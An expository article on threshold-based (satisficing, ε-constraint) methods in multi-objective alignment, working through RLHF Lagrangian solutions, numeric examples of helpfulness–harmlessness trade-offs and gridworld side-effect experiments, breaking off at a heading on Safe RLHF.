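# Satisficing constraints in multi-objective alignment: setting a threshold on a secondary reward, and what it costs the primary reward

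## Maximising one reward and requiring enough of another

Multi-objective alignment is the training or steering of a language model towards several goals at once, each with its own score. The usual pair is helpfulness, or how well an answer serves the user, and harmlessness, or how little damage it could do. The two scores often conflict, since a detailed answer to a risky question scores well on helpfulness but badly on harmlessness, so the developer needs a rule for combining them.

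Suppose a user asks how to open a lock without the key, and the assistant has three possible answers. Full instructions score 9 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness. A general explanation of how locks work scores 6 and 5. Advice to call a locksmith scores 4 and 9.

One rule is to choose the response with the highest total of helpfulness plus w times harmlessness. If w is 0.5, the full instructions win with 10 points. If w is 1, the locksmith wins with 13. The switch comes at a weight of 5/7, about 0.71. The general account doesn't win at any weight, although it is the obvious compromise.

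The other rule is to maximise helpfulness among the answers that reach a minimum level of harmlessness. With the level at 5, the rule excludes the full instructions and picks the general account, which scores 6 for helpfulness against 4 for the locksmith answer. The primary reward is the score that the rule maximises, the secondary reward is the score that only has to reach the minimum level, and the threshold is that level.

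*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), which introduced a threshold method called SITAlign, criticises weighted sums because good weights are hard to find when goals conflict, and because a sum assumes that more of every goal is always better. The first criticism is weaker than it looks, because somebody also has to choose the threshold. The second is stronger. Once an answer about a lock is safe enough, it is hard to say what a further point of harmlessness adds, yet maximising a weighted sum will keep reducing helpfulness to gain it.

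### Where the scores come from

The scores come from reward models. People or another AI system compare responses to the same prompt, and developers train a model to give a higher score to the preferred response. A cost model reverses the sign, so a higher score means more harm. These scores have no natural unit or zero. The harmlessness reward model in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* gave scores between −36 and 0, and nobody can tell what a score of −20 means without looking at the responses that get it.

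In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more probable. Researchers call the language model a policy in this setting and write it as π. For each prompt x, the policy gives a probability to every possible response y.

Left alone, this process tends to find responses that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore keep a copy of the model from before alignment, the reference policy π_ref, and charge the new policy for departing from it. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL penalty:

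D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ], averaged over responses drawn from π.

The penalty for departing from the reference policy is zero when the two policies agree, and grows as the new policy favours responses that the reference policy would rarely have produced. A coefficient β sets the weight of this penalty. With a high β, the new policy stays close to the reference policy, whatever the rewards are.

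A higher reward-model score after training is weak evidence of better answers, because the training optimised that score directly. Many papers therefore add a separate judge, often GPT-4, which compares two models' responses to the same prompt and picks the better one or calls a tie. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the new model wins, and the win-tie rate adds the ties. The win-tie rate can make the new model look better than it is. A rate of 60 per cent could mean 20 per cent wins, 40 per cent ties and 40 per cent losses, in which case the new model loses twice as often as it wins. Both rates also depend on the opponent, so they are not comparable across papers that use different comparison models.

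### Simon's satisficing, in two senses

Settling for enough is usually called satisficing, a term from the social scientist Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) saw no evidence that people make choices of any complexity as economists' models assumed, by knowing every option, ranking every outcome and picking the best. He set out some simpler procedures that they might follow instead. He introduced the word "satisfice" a year later, in a sequel about the environments in which choices take place.

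One of the procedures is a stopping rule. A man selling his house decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price. He must accept or refuse each offer before he sees the next, and he sells to the first buyer who offers enough. Simon anticipated the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but the seller may not have both offers at the same time. A real seller also can't work out the best acceptance price for each day, because he doesn't know the probability distribution of all future offers. Instead, he starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in.

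Simon (1978) defined satisficing in this sense in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*. The chooser has an aspiration about how good an option to look for and stops searching at the first option that meets it. The aspiration changes with experience, rising where good options are plentiful and falling where they are scarce.

Some machine learning research examines satisficing in this first sense. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) studies it in bandit problems, where a program chooses repeatedly among actions with unknown average rewards. The program looks for an action whose average reward exceeds a set level, and can stop exploring once it finds one. If the level is halfway between the average rewards of the best and second-best actions, only the best action qualifies, so satisficing becomes the same as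 optimising. If the level is above the best action's average reward, the search never settles, and in the paper's simulations it helped to adjust the level from the evidence. This work involves only one reward, and the level determines when to stop looking for more of it.

The 1955 paper also contains a procedure for several goals at once, and the two are easy to confuse because both involve a "satisfactory" level. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of the work and prestige has no common unit for them. Simon gave each goal i its own level k_i and counted an outcome V as satisfactory if V_i ≥ k_i for every i. This avoids the standard remedy, which is to impose a common unit by completely ranking all the combinations. Simon thought it mattered that his procedure needs no exchange rate between salary and climate, because people do not generally have a set of weights for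 comparing such things, and the complaint about weighted sums in alignment seventy years later is similar.

Threshold methods in alignment maximise the primary reward and treat the secondary one as a requirement to meet. The SITAlign paper cites Simon in support of this hybrid, but his rule for several goals sets a level for every goal and maximises none of them. A distinction he drew from linear programming, in the same paper as that rule, fits better. A feasible plan respects limits such as those on the work force and the steel supply, and an optimal plan is the feasible plan with the highest pay-off. If a planner wants only a sufficient pay-off, that requirement becomes one more inequality among the limits. A threshold method looks for an optimal plan, with a required level of harmlessness as one of the limits.

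The motive for satisficing has also changed. Simon's choosers satisfice to save effort and information. He estimated that looking for a good chess move instead of the best one could cut the lines of play to examine from about 10²⁴ to fewer than 100 in the two middle-game positions he tried. A threshold in RLHF doesn't save effort or information, and it usually adds work, because the developer needs a second reward model and some way of enforcing the limit. Its benefit is that the developer can state the goal without setting an exchange rate between the two rewards.

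Two of Simon's caveats also apply to alignment. First, he allowed that there may be no satisfactory option, in which case the chooser's aspirations fall until there is one. Most thresholds in alignment do not adjust automatically, so if no policy can reach the level, the problem has no solution and the developer has to lower it. Second, he accepted a required minimum as a practical substitute for optimising only if the chooser could set it "reasonably", and setting it reasonably is much of the difficulty in the alignment methods.

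### The general problem

In optimisation, keeping one objective and turning the rest into limits is called the ε-constraint method. The usual citation is *On a Bicriterion Formulation of the Problems of Integrated System Identification* (Haimes et al., 1971), a two-page article on jointly estimating a system's unknown parameters and optimising its operation. With two objectives f₁ and f₂, the method maximises f₁ subject to f₂ ≥ ε. Repeating this for different values of ε traces the trade-off curve, which gives the best attainable f₁ at each level of f₂. When the solver must pick one item from a list, the method can select compromises that no weighted sum will, such as the general account of how locks work.

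Applied to a language model, the problem becomes:

maximise over π:  E[r₁(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

subject to:  E[r₂(x, y)] ≥ b

Here r₁ is the primary reward, r₂ is the secondary reward, and b is the threshold. E is the average over a collection of prompts and the policy's responses to them.

Because the constraint applies to average harmlessness, a policy can meet it by mixing responses that score above and below the threshold. In the lock example, with b set at 5 and no KL penalty, the optimal policy gives the full instructions four times in seven and the locksmith advice three times in seven. Its average harmlessness is exactly 5, and its average helpfulness is about 6.9, compared with 6 for the general account. The policy satisfies the constraint even though more than half of the users get the answer that the threshold ruled out when it applied to each response. For this reason,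 some methods constrain more than the average.

Averaging also makes the two rules more alike. The mixture combines the two answers that tie at a weight of 5/7, so it also maximises the weighted sum at that weight. With averages and a KL penalty, every threshold that some policy can exceed has a matching weight, the multiplier λ, at which the weighted sum has the same optimum. The practical difference is which number the developer holds fixed. A fixed weight sets how much primary reward the policy will give up for each unit of harmlessness, so average harmlessness may fall if the prompts become more dangerous. With a fixed threshold, the weight rises until the policy reaches the required average. It is better to fix whichever number the developer has firmer views about, which for safety is usually the amount of harmlessness.

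A threshold can also have no effect. If b were 1.5, the full instructions would already satisfy it, and the optimum would be the same as with no constraint. Such a constraint is slack, and its multiplier is zero. A constraint that changes the solution is binding. Tightness therefore depends on how b compares with the score the model would get without the constraint, not on b alone.

### Floors, ceilings and the letter d

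Setting a minimum on a reward is equivalent to setting a maximum on its negative, treated as a cost. With c = −r₂, the requirement E[r₂] ≥ b becomes E[c] ≤ −b. Papers differ in the sign they give the cost threshold d. Some write E[c] ≤ d, so the maximum is d, while others write E[c] + d ≤ 0, so the maximum is −d.

| Form of the constraint | Score | To tighten it |
|---|---|---|
| E[r₂] ≥ b | reward, higher is better | raise b |
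| E[c] ≤ d | cost, lower is better | lower d |
| E[c] + d ≤ 0 | cost, lower is better | raise d |

A reader who assumes the second form when a paper uses the third will mistake the paper's strictest setting for its loosest. Other letters can be confusing too. In *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, β₁ is the weight on the KL penalty, while β₂, β₃ and so on are thresholds.

### What to ask of a threshold

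For every method of this form, we can ask what it constrains, where its threshold came from, and what happens to the primary reward as that threshold gets tighter.

The threshold may apply to an average over all prompts, an average over possible continuations of a half-written response, or something stricter. The lock example shows how much an average can differ from a limit on each answer. A developer might set the threshold's value using human safety labels, a judge's verdicts on sample responses, the measured point at which the reward model stops tracking quality, or a few trial runs. Only some of these methods tie the threshold to what a user would consider safe enough.

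Raising the threshold b on the secondary reward removes policies from the permitted set and adds none, so the best attainable value of the whole objective, the primary reward minus the KL penalty, cannot rise. The primary reward r₁ can still rise on its own. If the two rewards tend to favour the same responses, a tighter threshold may increase both while moving the policy further from the reference policy. Win rates can rise even if r₁ does not, because r₁ only approximates what the judge scores. A report of more helpfulness under a stricter harmlessness threshold is therefore not necessarily a mistake, but it does need an explanation.

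## A worked example: what each step of the threshold costs

The constrained problem for language models has an exact solution, which we can work out by hand when there are only three possible responses.

### The optimal policy

The standard method puts a price λ ≥ 0 on the constraint. The policy earns λ for every unit by which its average secondary reward exceeds the threshold b, and loses λ for every unit of shortfall. This gives the Lagrangian:

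L(π, λ) = E[r₁] + λ(E[r₂] − b) − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

For a fixed λ, maximising this is ordinary RLHF on the combined reward r₁ + λr₂, since the term −λb is the same for every policy. The best policy is

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r₁(x, y) + λr₂(x, y)) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for π_ref and put the result into the KL penalty. For each prompt, the combined reward minus the penalty then becomes

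β log Z(x) − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_λ).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only if π equals π_λ, so no other policy does as well.

The formula scales each response's reference probability up or down according to its combined reward. Any response the reference policy can produce keeps some probability, however harmful it is.

That leaves λ. As Latham and Moharrami (2026) show in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, λ for a binding threshold is the value at which the average of r₂ is exactly b, while for a slack one it stays at zero. There is only one such value, because the average rises steadily with λ:

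dE[r₂]/dλ = Var(r₂) / β

Here Var(r₂) is the variance of r₂ among the responses to a single prompt, averaged over prompts. It is positive as long as the responses differ in harmlessness, so tightening a binding threshold always requires a larger λ.

### Three answers to one prompt

Suppose the reference policy has three equally likely answers to a risky question. The full but harmful answer has helpfulness r₁ = 2 and harmlessness r₂ = −2, a careful answer has 1 and 1, and a refusal has 0 and 2. The reference policy averages 1 for helpfulness and 0.33 for harmlessness. Let β = 1.

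With λ = 0, the three answers get weights of e², e¹ and e⁰, or 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Average helpfulness goes up to 1.58 and average harmlessness drops to −0.91.

A threshold of 1 is easy to solve by hand. The careful answer scores 1, so its probability doesn't affect whether the policy passes. The harmful answer falls 3 short of the threshold and the refusal exceeds it by 1, so to meet the threshold exactly, the refusal must be three times as likely as the harmful answer. The ratio of their weights is exp(4λ − 2), and setting it to 3 gives λ = (2 + ln 3)/4, or about 0.77. The thresholds of 0, 1.5 and 1.9 need a numerical solution.

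| Threshold on E[r₂] | λ | Harmful / careful / refusal | E[r₁] | KL penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.91 or lower | 0 | 67% / 24% / 9% | 1.58 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 40% / 40% / 20% | 1.20 | 0.04 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 13% / 48% / 39% | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| 1.5 | 1.31 | 2% / 41% / 57% | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 1.9 | 3.20 | 0% / 10% / 90% | 0.10 | 0.77 | −0.67 |
| 2 | no finite value | 0% / 0% / 100% | 0 | 1.10 | −1.10 |
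| above 2 | no solution | | | | |

The objective is E[r₁] minus the KL penalty, and small mismatches in the table come from rounding.

A threshold of up to −0.91 is slack and doesn't reduce the primary reward. A developer who set it at −1 could truthfully report that the model satisfied it, even though it had no effect. The point at which the threshold starts to bind depends on β as well as on the rewards. If β were above about 4, the policy would stay so close to the reference policy that even a threshold of 0 would be slack.

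Beyond that range, each further unit of harmlessness lowers helpfulness by more than the last. Moving the threshold from 0 to 1 lowers E[r₁] by 0.46. Between 1 and 1.5, E[r₁] falls by 0.57 per unit, and between 1.5 and 1.9 it falls by 0.89 per unit. The policy loses the least helpfulness per unit of harmlessness when it replaces the harmful answer. Swapping that answer for the careful one gains 3 units of harmlessness and loses 1 of helpfulness, while swapping it for a refusal gains 4 and loses 2. Once the harmful answer is rare, the policy can only replace careful answers with refusals, which loses one unit of helpfulness for each unit of harmlessness gained.

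At a threshold of 0, the policy meets the constraint while giving the harmful answer 40 per cent of the time, much as in the lock example. Even at a threshold of 1, about one answer in eight is harmful. Latham and Moharrami state that their guarantee covers the expected score over prompts, not any single prompt or response.

### What the multiplier prices

λ is the marginal price of the threshold, and the price is in units of the objective, including the KL penalty. Suppose the developer raises the threshold by a small amount δ. The old optimum was the best policy at price λ, so any policy with δ more harmlessness must have an objective at least λδ lower. By the same argument at the new threshold, the loss is at most δ times the new, higher multiplier. Going from 0 to 1 should therefore cost between 0.33 and 0.77, and in the table the objective falls by 0.53.

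The fall in helpfulness alone is a different number. It depends on how the two rewards vary together among the responses to a prompt:

dE[r₁]/db = Cov(r₁, r₂) / Var(r₂)

with both averaged over prompts. When the constraint first binds, at −0.91, λ is zero but E[r₁] is already falling by 0.40 per unit. The objective hardly changes at that point because the KL penalty falls by as much as the reward does. The unconstrained policy had moved away from the reference policy towards harmful answers, and the threshold first pushes it back. By a threshold of 1 the policy is moving away again in the other direction, so λ is 0.77 while E[r₁] falls by only 0.50 per unit. A paper that reports λ has therefore not reported how much helpfulness the threshold cost.

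The multiplier also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every harmlessness score and the threshold leaves the policy unchanged but halves λ, so multipliers from different reward models are not comparable.

The trade-off also appears in real language models. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model with different values of λ. Larger values tended to make the model safer but less helpful, both in reward model scores and in comparisons judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

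### The same policies as a weighted sum

A developer could also get the policy in the third row by training on r₁ + 0.77r₂ without a threshold. Every threshold of this kind has a matching weight, and the proof is short.

The policy π_λ whose average harmlessness is exactly b maximises the objective plus λE[r₂]. Any policy that meets the threshold has at least as much harmlessness, so if it also had a higher objective, it would have a higher weighted sum than π_λ, which is impossible. So π_λ solves the constrained problem. Conversely, for any fixed weight λ, setting the threshold at the average harmlessness of π_λ gives the same policy.

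Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) proved a general version in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, for any set of policies that allows random mixtures. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) contains the corresponding result for the KL divergence, so a developer could replace the penalty β with a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference policy. A threshold on an average therefore doesn't make any new policies reachable.

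With the KL penalty, each λ has exactly one best policy, so policies cannot tie for best. Without the penalty, the lock example had a tie at a weight of 5/7. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar tie for an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible in a third place. Choosing at random between the two moves available at each step solves the problem, but no weighted sum makes that policy the only best one. If both weights are below 1, the agent neglects the two regions. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region permanently. If both equal 1, every policy scores the same.

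The equivalence also fails if each prompt has its own threshold. Suppose half the prompts are risky, like the example, and half are mild, with three equally likely answers that score (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 3). Without a constraint, harmlessness averages −0.91 on the risky prompts and 1.42 on the mild ones, or 0.26 overall. An overall threshold of 0 is therefore slack, and the policy still gives the harmful answer to two thirds of the risky prompts. A threshold of 0 on every prompt would need λ = 0.33 for the risky prompts and λ = 0 for the mild ones, so no single weight can replace it. Using 0.33 everywhere would reduce helpfulness on the mild prompts from 1.58 to 1.42, although they already met the threshold.

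A limit on each response is even less like a weighted sum. If no answer may score below 0, the policy must give the harmful answer zero probability, which no finite weight achieves. In the example, the best policy under this rule gives the careful answer 73 per cent of the time and otherwise refuses. Its helpfulness is 0.73, almost the same as under an average threshold of 1, where 13 per cent of answers are harmful. But its KL penalty is higher, at 0.52 instead of 0.12. Whether that matters depends on why the developer wanted to stay near the reference policy.

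Everything above describes exact optima, which neural network training doesn't reliably find. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) point out in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that the problem is well behaved when the policy can be any probability distribution, but not when it is a network with adjustable parameters. The network may be unable to represent the exact optimum. A run with a fixed weight and a run that adjusts λ during training, as Safe RLHF does, can therefore produce different models even if their targets are the same in theory. Methods that estimate λ in one step, such as SITAlign, may get the wrong value.

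### Room above the threshold

No answer in the example scores above 2 for harmlessness, so no policy can average more than 2. No policy can meet a threshold of 2.1, and training with a multiplier would keep raising λ without reaching that threshold.

A threshold of exactly 2 has a solution, which is to refuse every time. But no finite λ produces that policy, because π_λ always leaves some probability on the other two answers. The usual theory excludes this case by assuming Slater's condition, which requires that some policy exceed the threshold by a positive margin ρ. Under that condition, a finite λ exists.

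The margin also limits how large λ can be. Write J for the objective, E[r₁] minus the KL penalty, and let π̃ be a policy with margin ρ. At price λ, this policy would earn a bonus of at least λρ for its surplus harmlessness, and still could not beat the optimum π*. So

λ ≤ (J(π*) − J(π̃)) / ρ.

*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) uses this bound. Latham and Moharrami replace J(π*) with the best objective attainable without the constraint. Their bound is looser but doesn't require the constrained solution. For a threshold of 1.5, with constant refusal as π̃, the margin is 0.5 and the two bounds are about 2.5 and 4.8, while the true multiplier is 1.31.

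Both bounds grow as the margin shrinks. The true λ in the example grows more slowly but also without limit, from 3.20 at a threshold of 1.9 to 5.60 at 1.99 and 7.91 at 1.999. Helpfulness barely changes over that range, since there is almost none left to lose. λ keeps growing because the policy must eliminate its last careful answers, which the reference policy gave a third of the time.

A large λ also magnifies errors in the secondary reward model. In Latham and Moharrami's bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of the optimum, λ multiplies the error in r₂ but not the error in r₁. Raising the threshold by the possible error in r₂ guarantees, with high probability, that the policy meets the true constraint, but only if the policy can still reach the higher threshold. At a threshold of 1.9, allowing for an error of 0.1 would use up the whole margin.

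The highest attainable average of the secondary reward isn't known in advance for a language model, but it is easy to compute for a fixed list of candidate responses. Latham and Moharrami relied on this in an experiment where each prompt had two candidate responses. They reversed the usual roles, maximising safety subject to a threshold on helpfulness, and set the threshold 70 per cent of the way from the reference policy's average to the highest attainable one. In the three-answer example, the same rule gives a threshold of exactly 1.5. The rule guarantees that the threshold is below the highest attainable average whenever the candidates differ in the secondary reward. It doesn't establish that this level is good enough for anyone, and Latham and Moharrami say that the threshold is not an externally calibrated minimum.

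### When tightening is free

A binding threshold raises the primary reward when the covariance in the formula for dE[r₁]/db is positive, that is, when the two rewards tend to favour the same responses.

Consider a harmless question with three equally likely answers: a good one that scores (2, 2), a thin one that scores (1, 1) and an insulting one that scores (0, −2). With β = 1 and no constraint, helpfulness averages 1.58 and harmlessness 1.40, so any threshold up to 1.40 is slack. At 1.7 the constraint binds with λ = 0.36, and helpfulness rises to 1.75 because the policy moves from insulting and thin answers to good ones. The objective still falls, from 1.31 to 1.26, because the KL penalty rises from 0.27 to 0.49. The policy could have been this helpful without the threshold, but the added KL penalty would have outweighed the gain.

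The covariance is an average over prompts, so the result can depend on the mix of prompts. In a test set of mostly ordinary questions, average helpfulness may rise with the threshold even while answers to risky questions become less helpful.

Reports of gains on both rewards often come from comparing the new model with the reference policy. In Latham and Moharrami's experiment, the average safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60 on the training data, and helpfulness rose from −0.89 to −0.65. Both gains are relative to the reference policy, so they don't show how much the threshold reduced helpfulness. In the original three-answer example, the policy with a threshold of 0.35 also scores higher than the reference policy on both rewards, with 1.05 against 1 for helpfulness and 0.35 against 0.33 for harmlessness. Without the threshold, helpfulness would have been 1.58.

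## Gridworld agents with a threshold on side effects

Some work on thresholds before language models used gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. An agent in a gridworld has a task, such as reaching a goal square, and may cause damage along the way. *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale, Dazeley and colleagues, 2021) gave agents one reward for the task and a second for avoiding side effects. In the main variant, the task reward is the primary reward and the side-effect reward only has to reach a threshold.

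### Cap, rank, break ties

The agents use a form of Q-learning. For each action in each state, the agent estimates the total reward it will collect if it takes that action and acts well afterwards. This estimate is the action's Q-value. With two rewards, every action has two Q-values, so the agent needs a rule for comparing pairs of numbers.

The rule is thresholded lexicographic ordering. A lexicographic order works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, trace its use in Q-learning to Gábor and colleagues (1998). With a threshold τ on side effects, the agent chooses as follows:

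1. Cap each action's side-effect value at τ, so that any value above τ counts as τ.
2. Keep the actions with the highest capped value.
3. Among those, take the one with the highest task value.

Suppose a warehouse robot has to get past a shelf of glassware.

| Action | Task value | Side-effect value | Capped at −3 | Capped at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight past | 10 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Drive past slowly | 8 | −2 | −3 | −2 |
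| Take the long way round | 5 | −0.5 | −3 | −1 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | −3 | −1 |

With a threshold of −3, three actions tie and the robot drives past slowly, because that has the highest task value. With a threshold of −1, only the last two tie, and the robot takes the long way round. A threshold of −6 or lower rules out no action, so the robot drives straight past. At 0, it stays put and never does its job. Above 0, no action reaches the threshold, but unlike the constrained problem for language models, the rule still selects the action with the highest side-effect value, so the robot stays put.

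### Why this is not a constrained average

The ordering can also rank whole policies by the average total of each reward. This is close to the constrained average in the worked example, but without the KL penalty. Tercan and Prabhu point out that if some policy can meet all the thresholds, their order no longer matters and the problem becomes an ordinary constrained one. Q-learning differs because it applies the ordering to one action at a time.

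A policy that only had to average −1 for side effects could drive past slowly a third of the time and take the long way otherwise, for an average task value of 6, while the action-by-action rule gets 5. As the threshold rises from −3, the rule's task value stays at 8 until −2, drops abruptly to 5, stays there until −0.5 and then drops to 0. An error of 0.1 in one estimate can therefore lower the task value by 3 points if the threshold is close to −2. The rule also has no multiplier to trade task value against side effects, so an action that falls short of the threshold ranks below one that reaches it, even if its task value is a thousand times higher.

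Q-values estimate only future rewards, so they leave out damage the robot has already done. Suppose the threshold of −3 is meant to cover the robot's whole trip, and the robot has already done 3 points of damage. Driving past slowly has a side-effect value of −2, so it still passes, but it brings the total for the trip to −5. The correct threshold for the rest of the trip would be 0. To limit the total, either the threshold has to change with the damage already done, or the agent has to record that damage and add it to its estimates.

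The same difficulty removes Q-learning's usual guarantee of finding the best policy. That guarantee relies on the Bellman equation, which computes an action's value from its immediate reward and the value of the best next action. With a threshold on the total, the best next action can depend on how the agent reached its current state. Tercan and Prabhu note that the equation does not hold for this ordering, and they found that Q-learning with thresholds performs badly on a common kind of control problem, where reaching a goal has top priority and the other objectives concern the route. Their alternative adjusts the whole policy directly, improving the most important unmet objective while limiting the damage to higher-priority objectives.

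### Bottles, a box and two doors

Vamplew and colleagues' tasks are very small. The Farama Foundation's *Breakable Bottles*, a documentation page for a public library of test environments, describes two of them. In both, an agent with three possible actions must deliver two bottles along a row of five squares. It can carry both at once, but doing so gives it a 10 per cent chance of dropping one on each of the three middle squares, or about 27 per cent per trip. A dropped bottle breaks in BreakableBottles, while in UnbreakableBottles the agent can pick it up again.

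In Sokoban, a box blocks the agent's path. The agent can quickly push it into a corner, where it will be stuck, or push it aside, which takes longer but is reversible. In Doors, the agent can go through two doors or take a corridor around them.

The side-effect reward is based on a potential, a score for how far the world is from its original condition. The agent loses a point when it opens the doors and regains it when it has closed them, so changes that it reverses carry no net penalty. A separate test score, which is not given to the agent, is the task reward minus penalties for what the agent leaves behind: 50 points for each bottle on the ground, 25 for each wall touching the box and 10 for each open door.

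In Doors, leaving both doors open takes six moves and earns a task reward of 45 and a side-effect reward of −1. Closing them takes eight moves and earns a task reward of 43, while the corridor takes ten moves and earns 41, both with a side-effect reward of 0. With equal weights, leaving the doors open has the highest total reward, 44 against 43 for closing them, but its test score is only 25. A side-effect threshold of −0.5 rules out leaving the doors open, and closing them then has a higher task reward than the corridor.

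The threshold can also go on the task reward, with the side-effect reward breaking ties. If the task threshold is 40, all three routes meet it, and the side-effect reward does not distinguish between closing the doors and taking the corridor. If the task threshold is 44, the agent leaves the doors open however much harm that does. A third variant puts thresholds on both rewards and uses the uncapped values to break ties. With thresholds of 40 on the task reward and −0.5 on the side-effect reward, the agent closes the doors.

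Vamplew and colleagues found that threshold methods could balance the two rewards, but that an agent sometimes stopped doing anything useful during learning. This is probably because an agent that is still exploring with random actions runs a high risk of damage on any route that finishes the task, so doing nothing may be the only action that seems to meet the threshold.

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, obtained the test environments from Vamplew and colleagues and ran the side-effect variant again, with 5,000 episodes of learning and 100 repetitions. In a longer version of the paper, they also multiplied the side-effect reward by factors from 0.01 to 100. If the threshold stays where it is, a larger factor makes it tighter. These are the average test scores after learning:

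| Side-effect reward multiplied by | BreakableBottles | UnbreakableBottles | Sokoban | Doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17.32 | 43.70 | −4.00 | 25.00 |
| 0.1 | 27.58 | 43.70 | −4.00 | 25.00 |
| 1 | 36.00 | 43.63 | 40.00 | 43.00 |
| 10 | 36.00 | 43.12 | 40.00 | 43.00 |
| 100 | 36.00 | 37.80 | 40.00 | 43.00 |

With a factor of 0.1, the threshold no longer constrains the agent in Doors. Leaving the doors open now incurs a penalty of only 0.1, which meets any threshold of −0.1 or lower, and the score falls to 25, the same as with the equal-weight sum. In Sokoban, the agent goes back to pushing the box into the corner. Multiplying the task reward by the same factors hardly changed any of the results, since the task reward only breaks ties.

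Tightening the threshold beyond its original setting does not lower the score in three of the tasks, because the agent has already switched to the safe option and no stricter option exists. In UnbreakableBottles, where dropping a bottle is a minor nuisance, a factor of 100 lowers the score from 43.63 to 37.80. This is close to the 36 that an agent apparently gets in the breakable version by carrying one bottle at a time.

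A developer could instead set the threshold relative to the best attainable result. Tercan and Prabhu give the example of arriving at most 20 per cent later than the fastest possible time, rather than within 30 minutes. They report that the existing proof for this approach works only for allowances that are usually too small to be useful. Another problem is that the best result for side effects is often zero, in which case a 20 per cent allowance would permit none.

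### Soft maximin

Smith and colleagues object to thresholds partly because the right value may not be known in advance. They also doubt that a goal should have full priority just below a threshold and none just above it. Their alternative is a soft version of maximin, the rule of making the worst-scoring objective as good as possible. It gives more weight to an objective the worse it is doing, without ever ignoring the others. Their most successful formula, called SFELLA, transforms each value x and adds up the results:

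f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x > 0, and 1 − exp(−x) otherwise.

Each extra unit of gain counts for less than the last, and each extra unit of loss counts for more. The warehouse robot takes the long way round because that option has the highest total, about 1.1, compared with 0 for staying put, about −4.2 for driving past slowly and about −400 for driving straight past.

This removes the threshold, but someone still has to choose how large a value to assign to a broken glass, and the scale of the rewards has a similar effect to the threshold. If the side-effect values were ten times smaller, the robot would drive past slowly, and if they were a hundred times smaller, it would drive straight past.

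The longer version of the paper gives average test scores during and after learning. The last column is a plain weighted sum in which side effects count a hundred times as much as in the equal-weight sum.

| Task | Side-effect threshold | SFELLA | Equal-weight sum | Sum with side effects × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles, during | 1.81 | 6.54 | 1.48 | 6.05 |
| BreakableBottles, after | 36.00 | 36.00 | 27.42 | 36.00 |
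| UnbreakableBottles, during | 27.09 | 27.99 | 28.76 | 27.42 |
| UnbreakableBottles, after | 43.63 | 43.64 | 43.70 | 43.62 |
| Sokoban, during | 10.76 | −10.29 | −14.97 | 10.86 |
| Sokoban, after | 40.00 | 4.36 | −4.00 | 40.00 |
| Doors, during | 3.87 | 4.38 | −0.47 | 3.95 |
| Doors, after | 43.00 | 43.00 | 25.00 | 43.00 |

SFELLA learns faster than the threshold agent, but only in BreakableBottles is the difference large. In some runs there, the threshold agent's task reward stopped improving around episode 2,000 and did not catch up until about episode 4,000. Until it can meet the side-effect threshold, the threshold agent has little incentive to improve on the task, whereas SFELLA rewards progress on both objectives from the start. To test this explanation, the researchers rounded the side-effect values to coarser steps before applying the formula. SFELLA's score during learning in BreakableBottles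 fell from 6.61 with steps of 0.01 to 4.08 with steps of 1 and 1.39 with steps of 100. In UnbreakableBottles, the same rounding helped slightly.

The result is reversed in Sokoban. SFELLA's final score of 4.36 is exactly what 100 runs would average if 19 scored 40 and 81 scored −4. Multiplying the side-effect reward by ten raised the final score to 40, so SFELLA needed tuning too. The researchers had expected SFELLA to perform better than the threshold when the scale of the rewards changed, but concluded that the results did not support this.

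In the last column, where side effects have a weight of 100, the weighted sum matches the tuned threshold on every task after learning, to within 0.01. During learning, it scores slightly higher on three of the tasks and much higher on BreakableBottles. A single large weight is enough here because each task has only a few sensible routes and the safe one gives up little primary reward. The remaining argument for a threshold in these worlds is that it may be easier to choose than a weight, but that depends on knowing the scale of the side-effect reward.

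A later paper, *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, tested several versions of multi-objective Q-learning in environments where actions have random results, along with changes to the rewards intended to help. All of them had limitations, and noise in the Q-values was a critical obstacle to stable learning. This noise especially affects a hard threshold, because a small error can move an action from one side to the other.

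## Safe RLHF: a threshold learned from safety labels

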